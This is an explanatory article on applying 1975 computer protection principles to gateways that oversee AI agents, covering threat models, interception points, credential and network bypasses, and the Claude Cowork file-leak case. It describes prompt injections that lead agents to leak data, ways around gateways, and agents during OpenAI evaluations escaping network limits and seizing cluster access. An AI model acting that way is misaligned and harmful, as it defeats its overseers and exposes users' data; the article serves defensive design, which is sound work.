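# Classic computer protection principles applied to gateways that oversee AI agents

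## Oversight gateways and the 1975 protection principles

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that acts through tools such as a shell, a browser, a database or an email account. An oversight gateway is a component outside the model that an organisation places in the path of the agent's traffic, where it can allow, change, block or log each item. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of principles for mechanisms that control which programs may use which data. People who build gateways face much the same problem, but an agent is far less predictable than the programs of 1975.

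### Agents, gateways and guardrails

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that works for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. The user types a task in ordinary language, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with given arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model then produces the next call. For example, a user might ask an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. The agent would search the mailbox, retrieve messages and write a file, without anyone having written a program for that task.

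An agent's reach depends on what its owner has connected to it, and owners tend to connect a lot. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents by default had full access to all their tools and data and could call any tool at any time. An agent's reach can also extend through other agents. The filing *Agent Security RFI* notes that agents can pass text to each other directly or write it to shared memory, whereas a chatbot's output reaches another chatbot only if a person copies it across.

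A company might use an AI agent to answer support tickets. The agent's tools let it read a ticket, retrieve any customer's record from a database, and email any address, even if the record or address has nothing to do with the ticket. So the company puts a gateway between the agent and the tools. When the agent tries to send an email, the gateway compares the recipient with the address on the ticket and blocks the message if they differ.

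That comparison is a guardrail, meaning any check on an agent's inputs, outputs or actions, and it uses a fixed rule. As a second guardrail, the company could have another model read each draft and judge whether it gives away someone else's data. This check can catch things that no simple rule describes, but the model's verdicts can vary and can be wrong.

### The threats in view

The ticket itself may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction someone plants in text so that an agent will read it and follow it. For example, a ticket might contain an ordinary complaint and, further down, a request to send out other customers' records. The position paper *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that this works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's text as a single stream of tokens. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang,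 Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to an older one. Ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, and many software attacks have exploited this. Operating systems reduced the problem considerably by marking each region of memory as either writable or executable, never both, but nobody has an equally dependable way to mark the text given to a language model.

A flat ban on following instructions found in documents would severely limit the agent. Tool documentation, for example, is outside text written to change what the agent does. An agent summarising one entry in a bug tracker may also discover that the entry depends on another and read that one too, as its user would want. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from injection by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, both of which are hard for a gateway to establish.

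Users are a threat too, through carelessness or malice. An employee might approve a permission request without understanding it, or an administrator might write a policy that is too loose. A malicious user is worse, because he has a legitimate account and can ask the agent for things he could not fetch himself. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) says the biggest complication of a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

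A model can also overstep its task without anyone attacking it. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards institute, lists this risk separately from planted text and from models that someone corrupted during training. Its examples are specification gaming, where a model satisfies the letter of its objective in a way the designers did not intend, and the pursuit of other misaligned objectives. This has since happened at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' own safeguards switched off, agents got around network restrictions through shared infrastructure, compromised systems at the model-hosting company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents were working on their evaluation tasks,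 and no outside attacker directed them.

What the gateway has to do depends on how much of this a designer accepts. Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's agent and the user's direct requests are benign, and that threats come from outside services. A gateway built on that assumption could reasonably accept the support agent's statement about which customer it is serving. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and treats the model as a potential attacker of the gateway itself. The gateway then has to get the customer's identity from a source the agent cannot write to.

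### Why the checks sit outside the model

Developers train models to resist planted instructions and to stay within their task, and this training helps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it require engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

Training gives only probabilistic assurance. A model trained never to do something will comply with some probability, which depends on the input and everything else in the context. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. This is excellent protection against accidents, but an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns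 from each refusal may need far fewer. The rule that compares an email's recipient with the address on the ticket gives the same answer no matter how many times the attacker tries.

If an administrator narrows the set of actions that a gateway's explicit rules permit and changes nothing else, everything the gateway blocked before remains blocked. A developer who retrains a model to fix one failure has no comparable guarantee that the model will still avoid others.

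The gateway should therefore treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a process. "Untrusted" means that the security argument cannot depend on the model behaving well, not that the model is presumed hostile. A well-behaved model still reduces the gateway's work.

An outside rule blocks only what it covers, though. The recipient rule does not stop an agent from writing to the right customer and including the wrong customer's record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what people meant by it, and that checking this remains an open research problem. This gap in the case for outside enforcement explains why companies keep model-based checks despite their error rate.

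### Four principles and their reasons

In 1974 Saltzer listed five principles to describe the security of Multics, an early time-sharing system. A year later he and Schroeder expanded the list to eight in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The paper reports that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all succeeded. Security is a negative requirement, since one has to show that no unauthorised path exists anywhere, and there was no known method for building a large system without flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder instead offered principles drawn from experience, which they expected to reduce the number and seriousness of flaws.

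Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection mechanism as simple and small as possible. This is good advice for any software, but Saltzer and Schroeder stressed it for protection because errors that open an unwanted access path go unnoticed in normal use, when users don't try improper paths. If a bug stops the support agent from sending any email, someone complains within the hour, but if a bug lets it email anyone at all, it keeps answering tickets and nobody notices. Finding the second bug requires inspecting the mechanism line by line, which people can only do if it is small.

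The same concern about silence lies behind fail-safe defaults, the principle that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. If a designer makes a mistake in a mechanism that works by granting permission, it will probably refuse a legitimate request, and users will report that quickly. A mistake in a mechanism that works by listing what to exclude tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed. Designers of a large system will also give some objects too little consideration, and it is safer if the system refuses access to those objects by default.

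Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the primary underpinning of a protection system when designers apply it systematically. Checks must cover initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Designers should also be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For the support agent's gateway, checks therefore matter as much in the minute after a restart, or on the access route that engineers use during repairs, as they do for ordinary traffic.

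Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits damage, because an accident or error can only do as much harm as the rights behind it allow. It also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unforeseen ways, and fewer to audit when someone suspects misuse. A support agent that can read only the record of the customer who wrote in cannot leak the rest of the database, even if a ticket contains instructions to do so.

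The other four principles are open design (protection should not depend on keeping its workings secret), separation of privilege (requiring two keys is safer than requiring one), least common mechanism (users should share as little machinery as possible) and psychological acceptability (people apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use and matches their understanding of it).

Saltzer and Schroeder thought the eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. If a design violates one, the designer should review that part and make sure that the trouble is either accounted for or unimportant. A gateway that violates a principle therefore needs an explanation, but the violation alone doesn't mean the design has failed.

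### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

The 1975 list describes good design habits, but the slightly earlier *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what to build. It reports the work of an expert panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would write their own programs, and the panel assumed that one of these users might be malicious.

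Its answer was the reference monitor, a component that enforces the authorised relations between subjects, such as users and programs, and objects, such as files and devices. One can picture its rules as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. The support agent's row would show "read" under one customer record and "send" under one email address. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that puts the idea into practice:

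- It must be tamperproof, since a check that an attacker can alter is worthless.
- It must always be invoked. If the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases and always runs.

Anderson showed how a respected system of the day, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program had to call on the supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with that memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many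 for anyone to analyse. Anderson considered the record of successful penetrations enough to show that the system did not resist tampering. The flaw is relevant to agent gateways, which also sit among more privileged services that act on a caller's behalf.

Two of these requirements reappear in the 1975 list as complete mediation and economy of mechanism. Least privilege and fail-safe defaults mostly concern what the table should contain and what happens when a cell is empty. Anderson's panel also warned that if designers do not build security into a system from the start, there is little chance of securing it by retrofit. This warning applies to a gateway placed in front of existing tools and an existing network, since such a gateway is a retrofit.

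The reference monitor is one part of the trusted computing base, which consists of every part that must work correctly for the system to be secure. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms and the policy. The monitor may be spread over several enforcement points, such as tool gateways and the proxies that restrict outside network destinations, provided that together they check every security-relevant action beforehand and nothing can bypass them. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems of several agents, adds the identity provider, the approval service and the audit store to the base, and treats everything a model writes as data that can never authorise anything. *AgentKernel* (2026) likewise puts the agent, its model and its application code outside the base.

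A model is part of the trusted computing base if the system's security depends on the model behaving well, even if the architects' diagram places it outside. If the support agent's training is the only thing that keeps it from mailing out the customer database, then its model is in the base. In late 2025, Christodorescu and colleagues found many agent systems in this position, with a component at the centre of the base whose behaviour is probabilistic and often hard to interpret.

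### Which principles lasted

Smith (2012), a security writer and teacher, judged that five of the eight 1975 principles still thrived: least privilege, open design, fail-safe defaults, separation of privilege and least common mechanism. Economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability were no longer central to practice.

Smith argued convincingly that simplicity has no real market, since companies live by selling improvements and each improvement adds complexity. Much free software goes through the same cycle. He called complete mediation "sensible but obsolete" because modern networks divide access decisions among firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide correctly on its own. He based these views on textbooks, curriculum standards and his own experience, so they are an informed judgement about the profession rather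 than a measurement of deployed systems.

Of the lost principles, the two that matter here are ones a reference monitor needs. A gateway for agents is an attempt to restore the single checkpoint that, according to Smith, networks had lost. This may work because a tool call that names an action and its arguments is much easier to judge than a raw stream of network packets. But agents also use complete shells, interpreters and on-screen interfaces. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the resulting problem a semantic gap, because people state the policy in terms of customers and messages, while the gateway has to enforce it on commands and clicks.

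Saltzer and Schroeder doubted the value of merely recording a compromise, since a clever attacker could erase the record. But Smith later found that event logging had become an essential feature of every secure system. A gateway can make its log harder to erase by keeping it where the agent has no access.

### From time-sharing systems to agents

Serious work on applying these principles to agents began in 2025. In March, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* applied least privilege. In May, Zhang and colleagues argued more generally that anyone deploying agents at scale should consciously adopt the established principles, and illustrated this with a conceptual design called AgentSandbox. They used three of the 1975 principles (least privilege, complete mediation and psychological acceptability) and added defence in depth, a later principle of layering independent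 protections.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* followed in May 2026 and has since been revised to include the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. It keeps least privilege and complete mediation, takes tamper resistance from the reference monitor tradition, and adds control over information flow and allowance for human error. It uses these principles to classify eleven real attacks on agents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also builds on least privilege and complete mediation, but says only that fail-safe defaults and economy of mechanism can also apply. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) does more with fail-safe defaults, requiring every applicable layer of control to affirmatively allow an action before it proceeds. It says it applies the principles unchanged to a new setting.

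The 1975 principles may not apply to agents unchanged. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised what companies and researchers told NIST after its January notice. Commenters widely agreed that the fundamental principles of computer security remain relevant to agents but will need adapting. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists a deterministic enforcement layer and least privilege across tools and code execution among the most repeated requests. These requests show what commenters want, but they are not strong evidence that it is feasible.

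Least privilege shows why the principles are hard to adapt to agents. It presumes that somebody knows the job in advance, as the developer of a phone app does when choosing its permissions. An agent's job isn't known until the user describes it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the case of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. By then its context contains text that strangers wrote, so prompt injection could compromise a policy derived from that context. Wiping the context first is safe, but it discards the agent's work. Having a second model write the policy puts a probabilistic component back into the trusted computing base.

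## How a gateway intercepts an agent's action and decides on it

### The path of one tool call

Suppose the support agent has read a ticket and drafted an answer. Its model produces a tool call that names the email tool and supplies a recipient, a subject line and a body. The gateway has to intercept this call before the harness (the program around the model) runs the tool, because nobody can take back a sent email.

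The gateway first parses the call and compares it with the tool's declared format. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that places the gateway in the operating system's kernel, puts simple checks first. After the format check, it compares the agent's trust level with the minimum for that tool and applies a rate limit. It considers the content of the arguments and the policy only after these checks. An agent of unknown origin can't use the shell tool with any arguments, so the gateway doesn't need to analyse them.

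Identifying the caller is harder, because the call comes from the agent's account but the agent is working for someone else. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its subagents and the tool itself. A valid credential proves which agent is calling, but not that the right person authorised the action. A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, if the support agent's account can email anyone, a stranger can submit a ticket that persuades the agent to send an email for them.

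Next the gateway consults the policy. Designers often split this work between an enforcement point, which holds the call, and a decision point, which evaluates the rules. *Mandato* (2026) keeps its enforcement point minimal and leaves permissions, revocations and quotas to the decision point. In the Oathpost system, described in Shaw's *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), the enforcement point sends the caller's organisation, role and identity, the tool, its arguments, the destination and counts of recent calls. The decision point returns a verdict on every rule (pass, fail or not applicable), so an administrator can later find every reason for a refusal, not just the first.

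The gateway can then allow the call, block it, escalate it or change it, for example by removing an access key from the arguments. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, Errico (2026) divides escalation into asking a person for approval and deferring the call until more information arrives. The gateway might defer a change of credentials requested outside the usual maintenance window. Errico also wants the gateway to keep a history of the session, because an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to email outsiders, but emailing outsiders right after reading the records amounts to a leak. When Mandato escalates a call, it shows the approver the call and the policy clause that triggered the escalation.

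Oathpost's decision point writes its log entry before it returns an answer. Each entry includes a hash (a short digest) of the previous one, so if anyone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next.

The tool's result should go through the gateway too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a valid request can return secret data the agent has no right to receive. The result may also contain a planted instruction. An email inbox is an example of both problems, since the agent needs permission to read it and strangers write most of its contents.

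### Where a check can sit

Many tools now run behind servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server lists its tools with a description and argument format for each, and any agent that supports the protocol can call them in the same way. A gateway in front of such servers can therefore parse every call without custom code for each tool.

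That is only one place where an organisation can put a check, and the place it chooses determines what information the check can use.

| Place | What the check can inspect | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of the model provider | Prompts and replies, including the tool calls that the model proposes | Whether a call runs, and what it does |
| Gateway in front of tools | Tool name, arguments and result of each call sent through it | The user's original request, unless the harness passes it on; local files, shell commands and direct connections |
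| Hook inside the agent program | Tool name, arguments, the conversation and earlier steps | Code that does not use the hook; what a program does after it has started |
| Network proxy | The destination, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | The tool's definition and the user's purpose; anything that stays on the machine |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started, connections made | Tool, session and purpose; the content of encrypted traffic |

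A proxy in front of the model provider can filter text, but the tools run elsewhere. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) puts products that only filter text this way in the same class as agents with no enforcement.

A gateway in front of the tools is easy to install, because the owner only has to change the address where the agent looks for them. Errico expects tool calls to fail if the gateway goes down. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) lists this single point of failure as a drawback, along with delay and the work of running one more system. Mandato keeps agents from going around the gateway by having the tool servers accept connections only from it. This works for those servers but doesn't block an agent's other routes to the outside.

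A hook inside the agent program has the most context, including the user's own words. However, it is easier to bypass than a separate gateway, because a bug or malicious code in the same program can call a tool directly. Errico rates the operating system as the hardest place to bypass, but a check there has no record of what the user asked for.

Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect and worked out which of them a check could cover, depending on where it sits. A gateway for remote tool servers covers one path without further conditions, or three if the owner also sends local tool servers through it. The harness's permission system covers five, and a check in the operating system covers 13.

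They then ran a fixed set of 15 actions across four of those paths and compared each product's records with the kernel's. The operating-system figure turned out to be an upper limit. ActPlane, the product they tested at that level, checked seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls because it had no hooks on those channels. Most of the products they classified intercept actions at places with narrower coverage.

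Shaw applied one policy at four places: a wrapper around each tool in the agent's code, a coding agent's hook, a network proxy and an MCP gateway. The other three made the same decision as the wrapper on every test case they could express, in 1,865 comparisons per run. However, of 1,540 cases, the network proxy could not express 367, the hook 1,188 and the MCP gateway 1,195. Most of the hook's and gateway's failures to express a case came from the way the test suite drove them.

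If a call reaches Oathpost's decision point with no network destination attached, the rule that restricts destinations counts as "not applicable" and the call goes ahead. So a company that puts an allowlist of destinations behind an MCP gateway without configuring targets for its tools has no control over destinations there. An administrator could easily miss this without reading the log, which records that the rule didn't apply.

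The interception points also differ in speed. The median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the wrapper, 43.9 in the hook, 54.7 in the network proxy and 91.8 in the MCP gateway. Shaw built Oathpost and ran all the tests on one laptop, so the order from fastest to slowest is probably more informative than the exact times.

### The semantic gap

Toyoda and colleagues give the example of an agent reading a file. A gateway receives the name of the file-reading tool and a path. A check in the harness receives the same details, plus the point in the conversation where the agent made the call. The kernel records that some process opened a file at that path. None of this information shows whether the file contains anything sensitive or whether the task requires reading it.

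Older systems handled the same difficulty with layers, writing each rule at a level where its terms had meaning. An operating system controls which folders a web browser may write to, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. An agent turns an English sentence into a tool call with no such layers in between. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also notes that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages can't express.

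*AgentSight* (2025) addresses the gap at the operating system level. A monitor there receives a large number of low-level events. It has to separate the agent's events from everything else on the machine, then determine whether together they carry out what the user asked for.

In practice, administrators write rules about something the gateway can check and hope it corresponds to what they care about. The support agent's rule, that the recipient must match the address on the ticket, is a good substitute for "tell customers only about their own affairs", but it will block a reply to a customer who asks for the answer at a second address. A model-based check could detect that request in the ticket, though it would sometimes be wrong.

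*AgentKernel* instead checks the same action at two levels, and argues that either level alone leaves a gap. A tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start other programs or open files that it never declared. A kernel check stops this but has no information about why the agent is acting. AgentKernel therefore judges the call first, using the agent's identity and the origin of its inputs, then derives a list of permitted system operations and installs it in the kernel before the tool starts. The kernel can then block operations that the argument check would miss, but someone still has to translate the purpose of the call into the right list of operations.

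Toyoda and colleagues also recommend pairing a check in the harness with one in the kernel. Their results suggest that combining a harness check with a gateway is less useful than it sounds, because the pair gives more detail about the same calls but covers no additional paths.

### Aegis and its test results

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a complete system for checking tool calls before they run. One component sits inside the agent program and modifies the libraries that connect it to a model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, this component pauses execution and sends the call to a separate gateway. The system supports 14 agent frameworks, and developers don't have to rewrite their agents to use it.

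The gateway first extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including text in nested structures. If it reaches its size limit before the end, it flags the call as suspicious. It then checks the text against 22 patterns for seven kinds of danger, such as database attacks, access to sensitive files and leaks of personal data. The content of the arguments takes precedence over the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't get through just because its tool has a harmless name. Finally, the gateway applies the organisation's own policies.

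Aegis returns one of three decisions: allow, block or pending. A pending call freezes the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer looks at the call's arguments and the reasons for concern. Aegis signs every log entry and chains it to the previous one.

In the tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attack instances and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, or 1.2%. Over 1,000 calls on a local installation, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would not notice the added delay.

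Catching all 48 attacks shows that Aegis works as designed, in that it intercepts the calls in time and its patterns match the attacks they describe. The result doesn't show what share of real attacks Aegis would stop, because Yuan and colleagues chose the attacks themselves, from published techniques, and six of the seven attack categories are also in the pattern list. Even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks, seeing no misses would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. An attacker who has read the patterns will write something they don't match, and Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis may miss new variants. Aegis also offers no protection against calls an agent makes outside the modified libraries.

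All six false positives were ordinary database queries that joined two conditions with "or". The 1.2% false positive rate therefore depends on how many such queries were in the sample, and it could be much higher for an agent that mostly searches a database. Aegis allows each agent 100 calls a minute. At that pace, even a 1.2% rate means more than one wrongly flagged call a minute.

*GatewayBench* (2026) made a broader comparison, testing seven MCP gateways with live agents on 450 tasks, some ordinary and some adversarial. It added up to 1,500 irrelevant tools. Results depended jointly on the model and the harness, so a gateway's score with one agent may not carry over to another. A test that uses a fixed list of calls can't detect this. Cost and time limited GatewayBench's main experiments to a single run, which weakens its findings.

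### Judging the request that the service will act on

A gateway can apply its rules correctly and still fail if it approves one request and the receiving service acts on a different one. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines agentgateway, an open-source project, for this problem and sets out three "contracts" that a gateway should keep.

The translation contract requires each tool argument to stay in its intended field. Gateways often let agents use an ordinary web service by converting tool arguments into a web request with a path, a query and headers (labelled lines before the content). Another researcher found that in four gateways, including agentgateway, an argument could change other parts of the request. The gateway could then approve a harmless-looking call and itself build a different one. The four projects used different programming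 languages and network software, which suggests that this is an easy mistake to make. Agentgateway now encodes the values so they remain plain data, accepts only headers the service has declared, and prevents arguments from replacing protected headers.

Under the inspection contract, a policy must be able to tell whether it has the complete request, because gateways limit how much they hold in memory. Before version 1.4.0, agentgateway gave its rules only the beginning of an oversized request, didn't indicate that anything was missing, and forwarded the whole request. A rule against certain content could therefore pass a request that contained it after the part the rule received. The new version gives a rule the text only if all of it fits, and otherwise the rule fails to evaluate. A "deny" rule that fails to evaluate still doesn't block the request, so the project's documentation recommends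 "allow" or "require" rules where a failure has to stop the request. Aegis avoids this problem by treating a truncated call as suspicious.

The session contract ties a session to the service for which the client opened it. Older versions of MCP let a client resume a session by sending its identifier. Agentgateway took the authorisation rules from the current request and the connection from the session, but never checked that both were for the same service. A client could reach a tightly restricted service under the rules of a permissive one. The project rated the flaw as high severity, 8.1 out of 10. Agentgateway now stores the service's identity with each session and rejects requests for a different service. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against reusing the result of an earlier check, whereas Agentgateway made a new check each time but could apply the wrong service's rules.

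MCP's July 2026 version removed these sessions, and the session flaw with them, but the other two contracts still matter. The new version also raises the same issue in another form. The Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) requires each web request to repeat the operation and tool name in its headers, so that a gateway can route calls without reading the content. This should help, because according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts agentgateway, most organisations it had seen never wrote rules that required looking inside MCP traffic. But a request could name one tool in its headers and another in its content. The protocol requires servers to reject such requests, so a gateway that decides on headers alone depends on every server behind it to compare the two. For those rules, the servers are therefore part of the trusted computing base.

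Mismatches of this kind are hard to find by testing because the gateway often reaches the right decision anyway. Shaw deliberately made Oathpost's enforcement points drop the arguments from the calls they reported. The decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and the test suite caught the fault in those cases only because it also compared the recorded request with the original. Shaw's tests also found a real defect in the coding agent's hook. For a few unusual argument values, the hook failed while preparing the call and never consulted the decision point. The hand-written test cases had missed this defect, and finding it took 1,360 machine-generated ones.

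## Complete mediation and direct access to model providers

A gateway can only check the calls that reach it. If an agent can reach the model provider some other way, it can choose whether to follow the gateway's rules. Complete mediation makes those rules enforceable, and it depends largely on things outside the gateway: who holds which credentials, which connections the network permits, and which callers the provider accepts.

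### How a call avoids the gateway

Suppose the support agent's program sends its prompts to an address in a settings file, and the company has entered the gateway's address there. The gateway removes payment details from each prompt, logs it and forwards it to the provider. But the provider accepts requests at its public address from anyone with a valid API key, a secret string that identifies an account. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of credential a ticket, because it counts as proof of authority for whoever presents it.

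If the agent can read a file containing the company's key, and its machine can connect to the provider, it can call the model directly. A script the agent wrote can do the same, and so can an engineer trying to save time. The payment details then leave the company unfiltered, and the gateway has no record of the call.

Many copies of a key may exist. In its guidance on Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that hosts OpenAI's models, Microsoft notes that programs that can't use the company's own identity system must share a single key with full access. Any of those programs can then use the key to bypass a gateway that the company adds later.

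### Keeping the provider's keys in the gateway

The usual remedy is to give the provider's credential only to the gateway. Microsoft recommends that each program authenticate to the gateway, which then calls the model under its own identity. The gateway can store a provider key or, better, use a managed identity, which the cloud platform issues so that nobody has to handle a key. Some gateways instead pass on the program's credential. Microsoft warns that a company with such a gateway must make sure programs can't bypass it, because each program holds a credential the provider will accept.

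This remedy works only if no other valid keys remain. Azure customers can disable key access entirely, but Microsoft tells customers of its global cloud to allow a few minutes for the change to take effect. According to its documentation for Azure in China, the change usually takes effect within minutes but can take several hours, because the shared service that checks keys may keep using cached settings. Microsoft advises customers there to send a request with the old key and confirm that the service refuses it. Relying on cached settings is the kind of remembered authority check that the 1975 paper warned about, and during the delay, anyone with a revoked key can still bypass the gateway.

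A company may also hold provider keys without knowing it. For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, and developers put them in public web pages. Willison (2026) explains that such a key is harmless until someone enables the API for Gemini, Google's model, and then the key can call the model. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, reported a scan of millions of websites that found nearly 3,000 such keys, some of them Google's own. The security company that ran the scan has an interest in the problem, but the mechanism is clear. An administrator who searched for "Gemini keys" would have missed these because nobody created them as Gemini keys.

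### Closing the other network routes

A company can also make a leaked key useless by refusing connections that don't come from the gateway. Microsoft recommends giving the model service a private endpoint, which is an address inside the company's virtual network, and writing network rules that let only the gateway connect to it. It also recommends switching off public access unless the workload requires it.

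That last step is easy to forget, since adding a private route doesn't close the public one. Google Cloud says the APIs of its Agent Platform, which hosts models and agents, are reachable from the internet by default, though callers need permission to use them. Private connections leave that public access in place. To remove it, a customer has to set up a service perimeter, a boundary around chosen cloud services that blocks outside requests unless the customer has made an exception.

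The perimeter has its own gaps. If a customer deploys an agent on Google's hosted runtime before adding the project to a perimeter, the agent stays outside the protection and keeps its access to the public internet. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that mediation cover initialization as well as normal operation applies here, because the protection depends on the order of two setup steps. Google's request and response logging is also unavailable inside a perimeter, so a customer who closes the route loses a record that could help show it is closed.

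These rules mostly protect the company's own model service. They don't stop the agent's machine from connecting to another provider. That requires egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a system may contact. The strictest version lets the agent's machine connect only to the gateway. Few useful agents can work under that restriction, and each additional destination may offer an indirect route to a provider if it can relay messages.

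### Having the provider refuse other callers

The provider can also do part of the checking. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers to make sure their credentials work only from networks they expect. In August 2025 it added conditions that let a customer require requests to arrive through the customer's own private endpoints, without having to list every endpoint by hand (AWS, 2025). If only the gateway can use those endpoints, a valid credential that has been stolen won't work from anywhere else. However, AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* cautions that the conditions don't cover every service and can give unintended results on those they don't cover.

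AWS lets customers of Bedrock, its service for hosted models, attach a policy to the private endpoint specifying who may call which models. The example policy in the AWS documentation grants the listed actions to everyone on all models, so an administrator who copied it unchanged would have a policy that doesn't restrict callers.

These measures tie the company's own credentials to the gateway, so they don't affect an attacker who brings a credential for a different account.

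### The Claude Cowork case

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described a data leak of this kind involving Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The machine can open a folder that the user chooses, but the user's credentials stay outside it. All network traffic from the machine passes through an egress proxy with an allowlist of destinations, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function.

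An outside party reported how files could leave anyway. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The proxy allowed the request because Anthropic's API was on its list of allowed destinations, and the files reached the attacker's account.

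All traffic had gone through the proxy, and the proxy had applied its rule correctly. The rule checked the request's destination but not whose credential it carried. Keeping the user's key away from the agent didn't help either, because the attacker had supplied another key.

The proxy did not meet the 1975 requirement to identify the source of every request reliably. The request came from a particular user's virtual machine but carried the credential of a stranger's account. The proxy could have compared the two, but it checked only the destination. Anthropic's servers received a valid key and could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

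Anthropic therefore put the fix inside the virtual machine, where a request's origin is known. A second proxy there intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests whose key is the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy closely resembles the guard in the 1975 paper, who requires something the visitor has to match something he knows.

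The drawback of this location is that the new proxy shares a machine with code that the agent runs. A check inside the machine can identify the source of a request better than one outside it, but is easier to tamper with. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's design. Two of them sit outside the machine's operating system and would still work if an agent gained full control of it.

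Anthropic now suggests treating an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent every function anyone can reach at that address. It had previously thought of an entry as a filter on destinations. Permission to contact Anthropic's API had included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. Similarly, a company that lists a file-sharing site so that its support agent can download product manuals has also let the agent upload customer records to a stranger's folder there. Anthropic had custom-built the proxy that failed, while the standard isolation software around it held.

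Anthropic also concluded that defences in the model could not have helped, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. That seems too strong for this case. Training against prompt injection is supposed to make a model resist instructions hidden in a file, and a model that resisted them would not have uploaded the files. But the company couldn't have relied on that resistance, and a check on the credential stops the upload whether or not the model is fooled.

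### Checking whose account a request uses

Cloud security teams already knew about this type of failure. By November 2024, AWS had described a version involving developers instead of agents, in which an employee brings personal credentials into the company network and uses them to move company data to a personal account. AWS's remedy is a policy on the private endpoint that admits only the organisation's own identities and AWS services acting on its behalf. This policy would refuse the stranger's key, whereas a list of allowed destinations would not.

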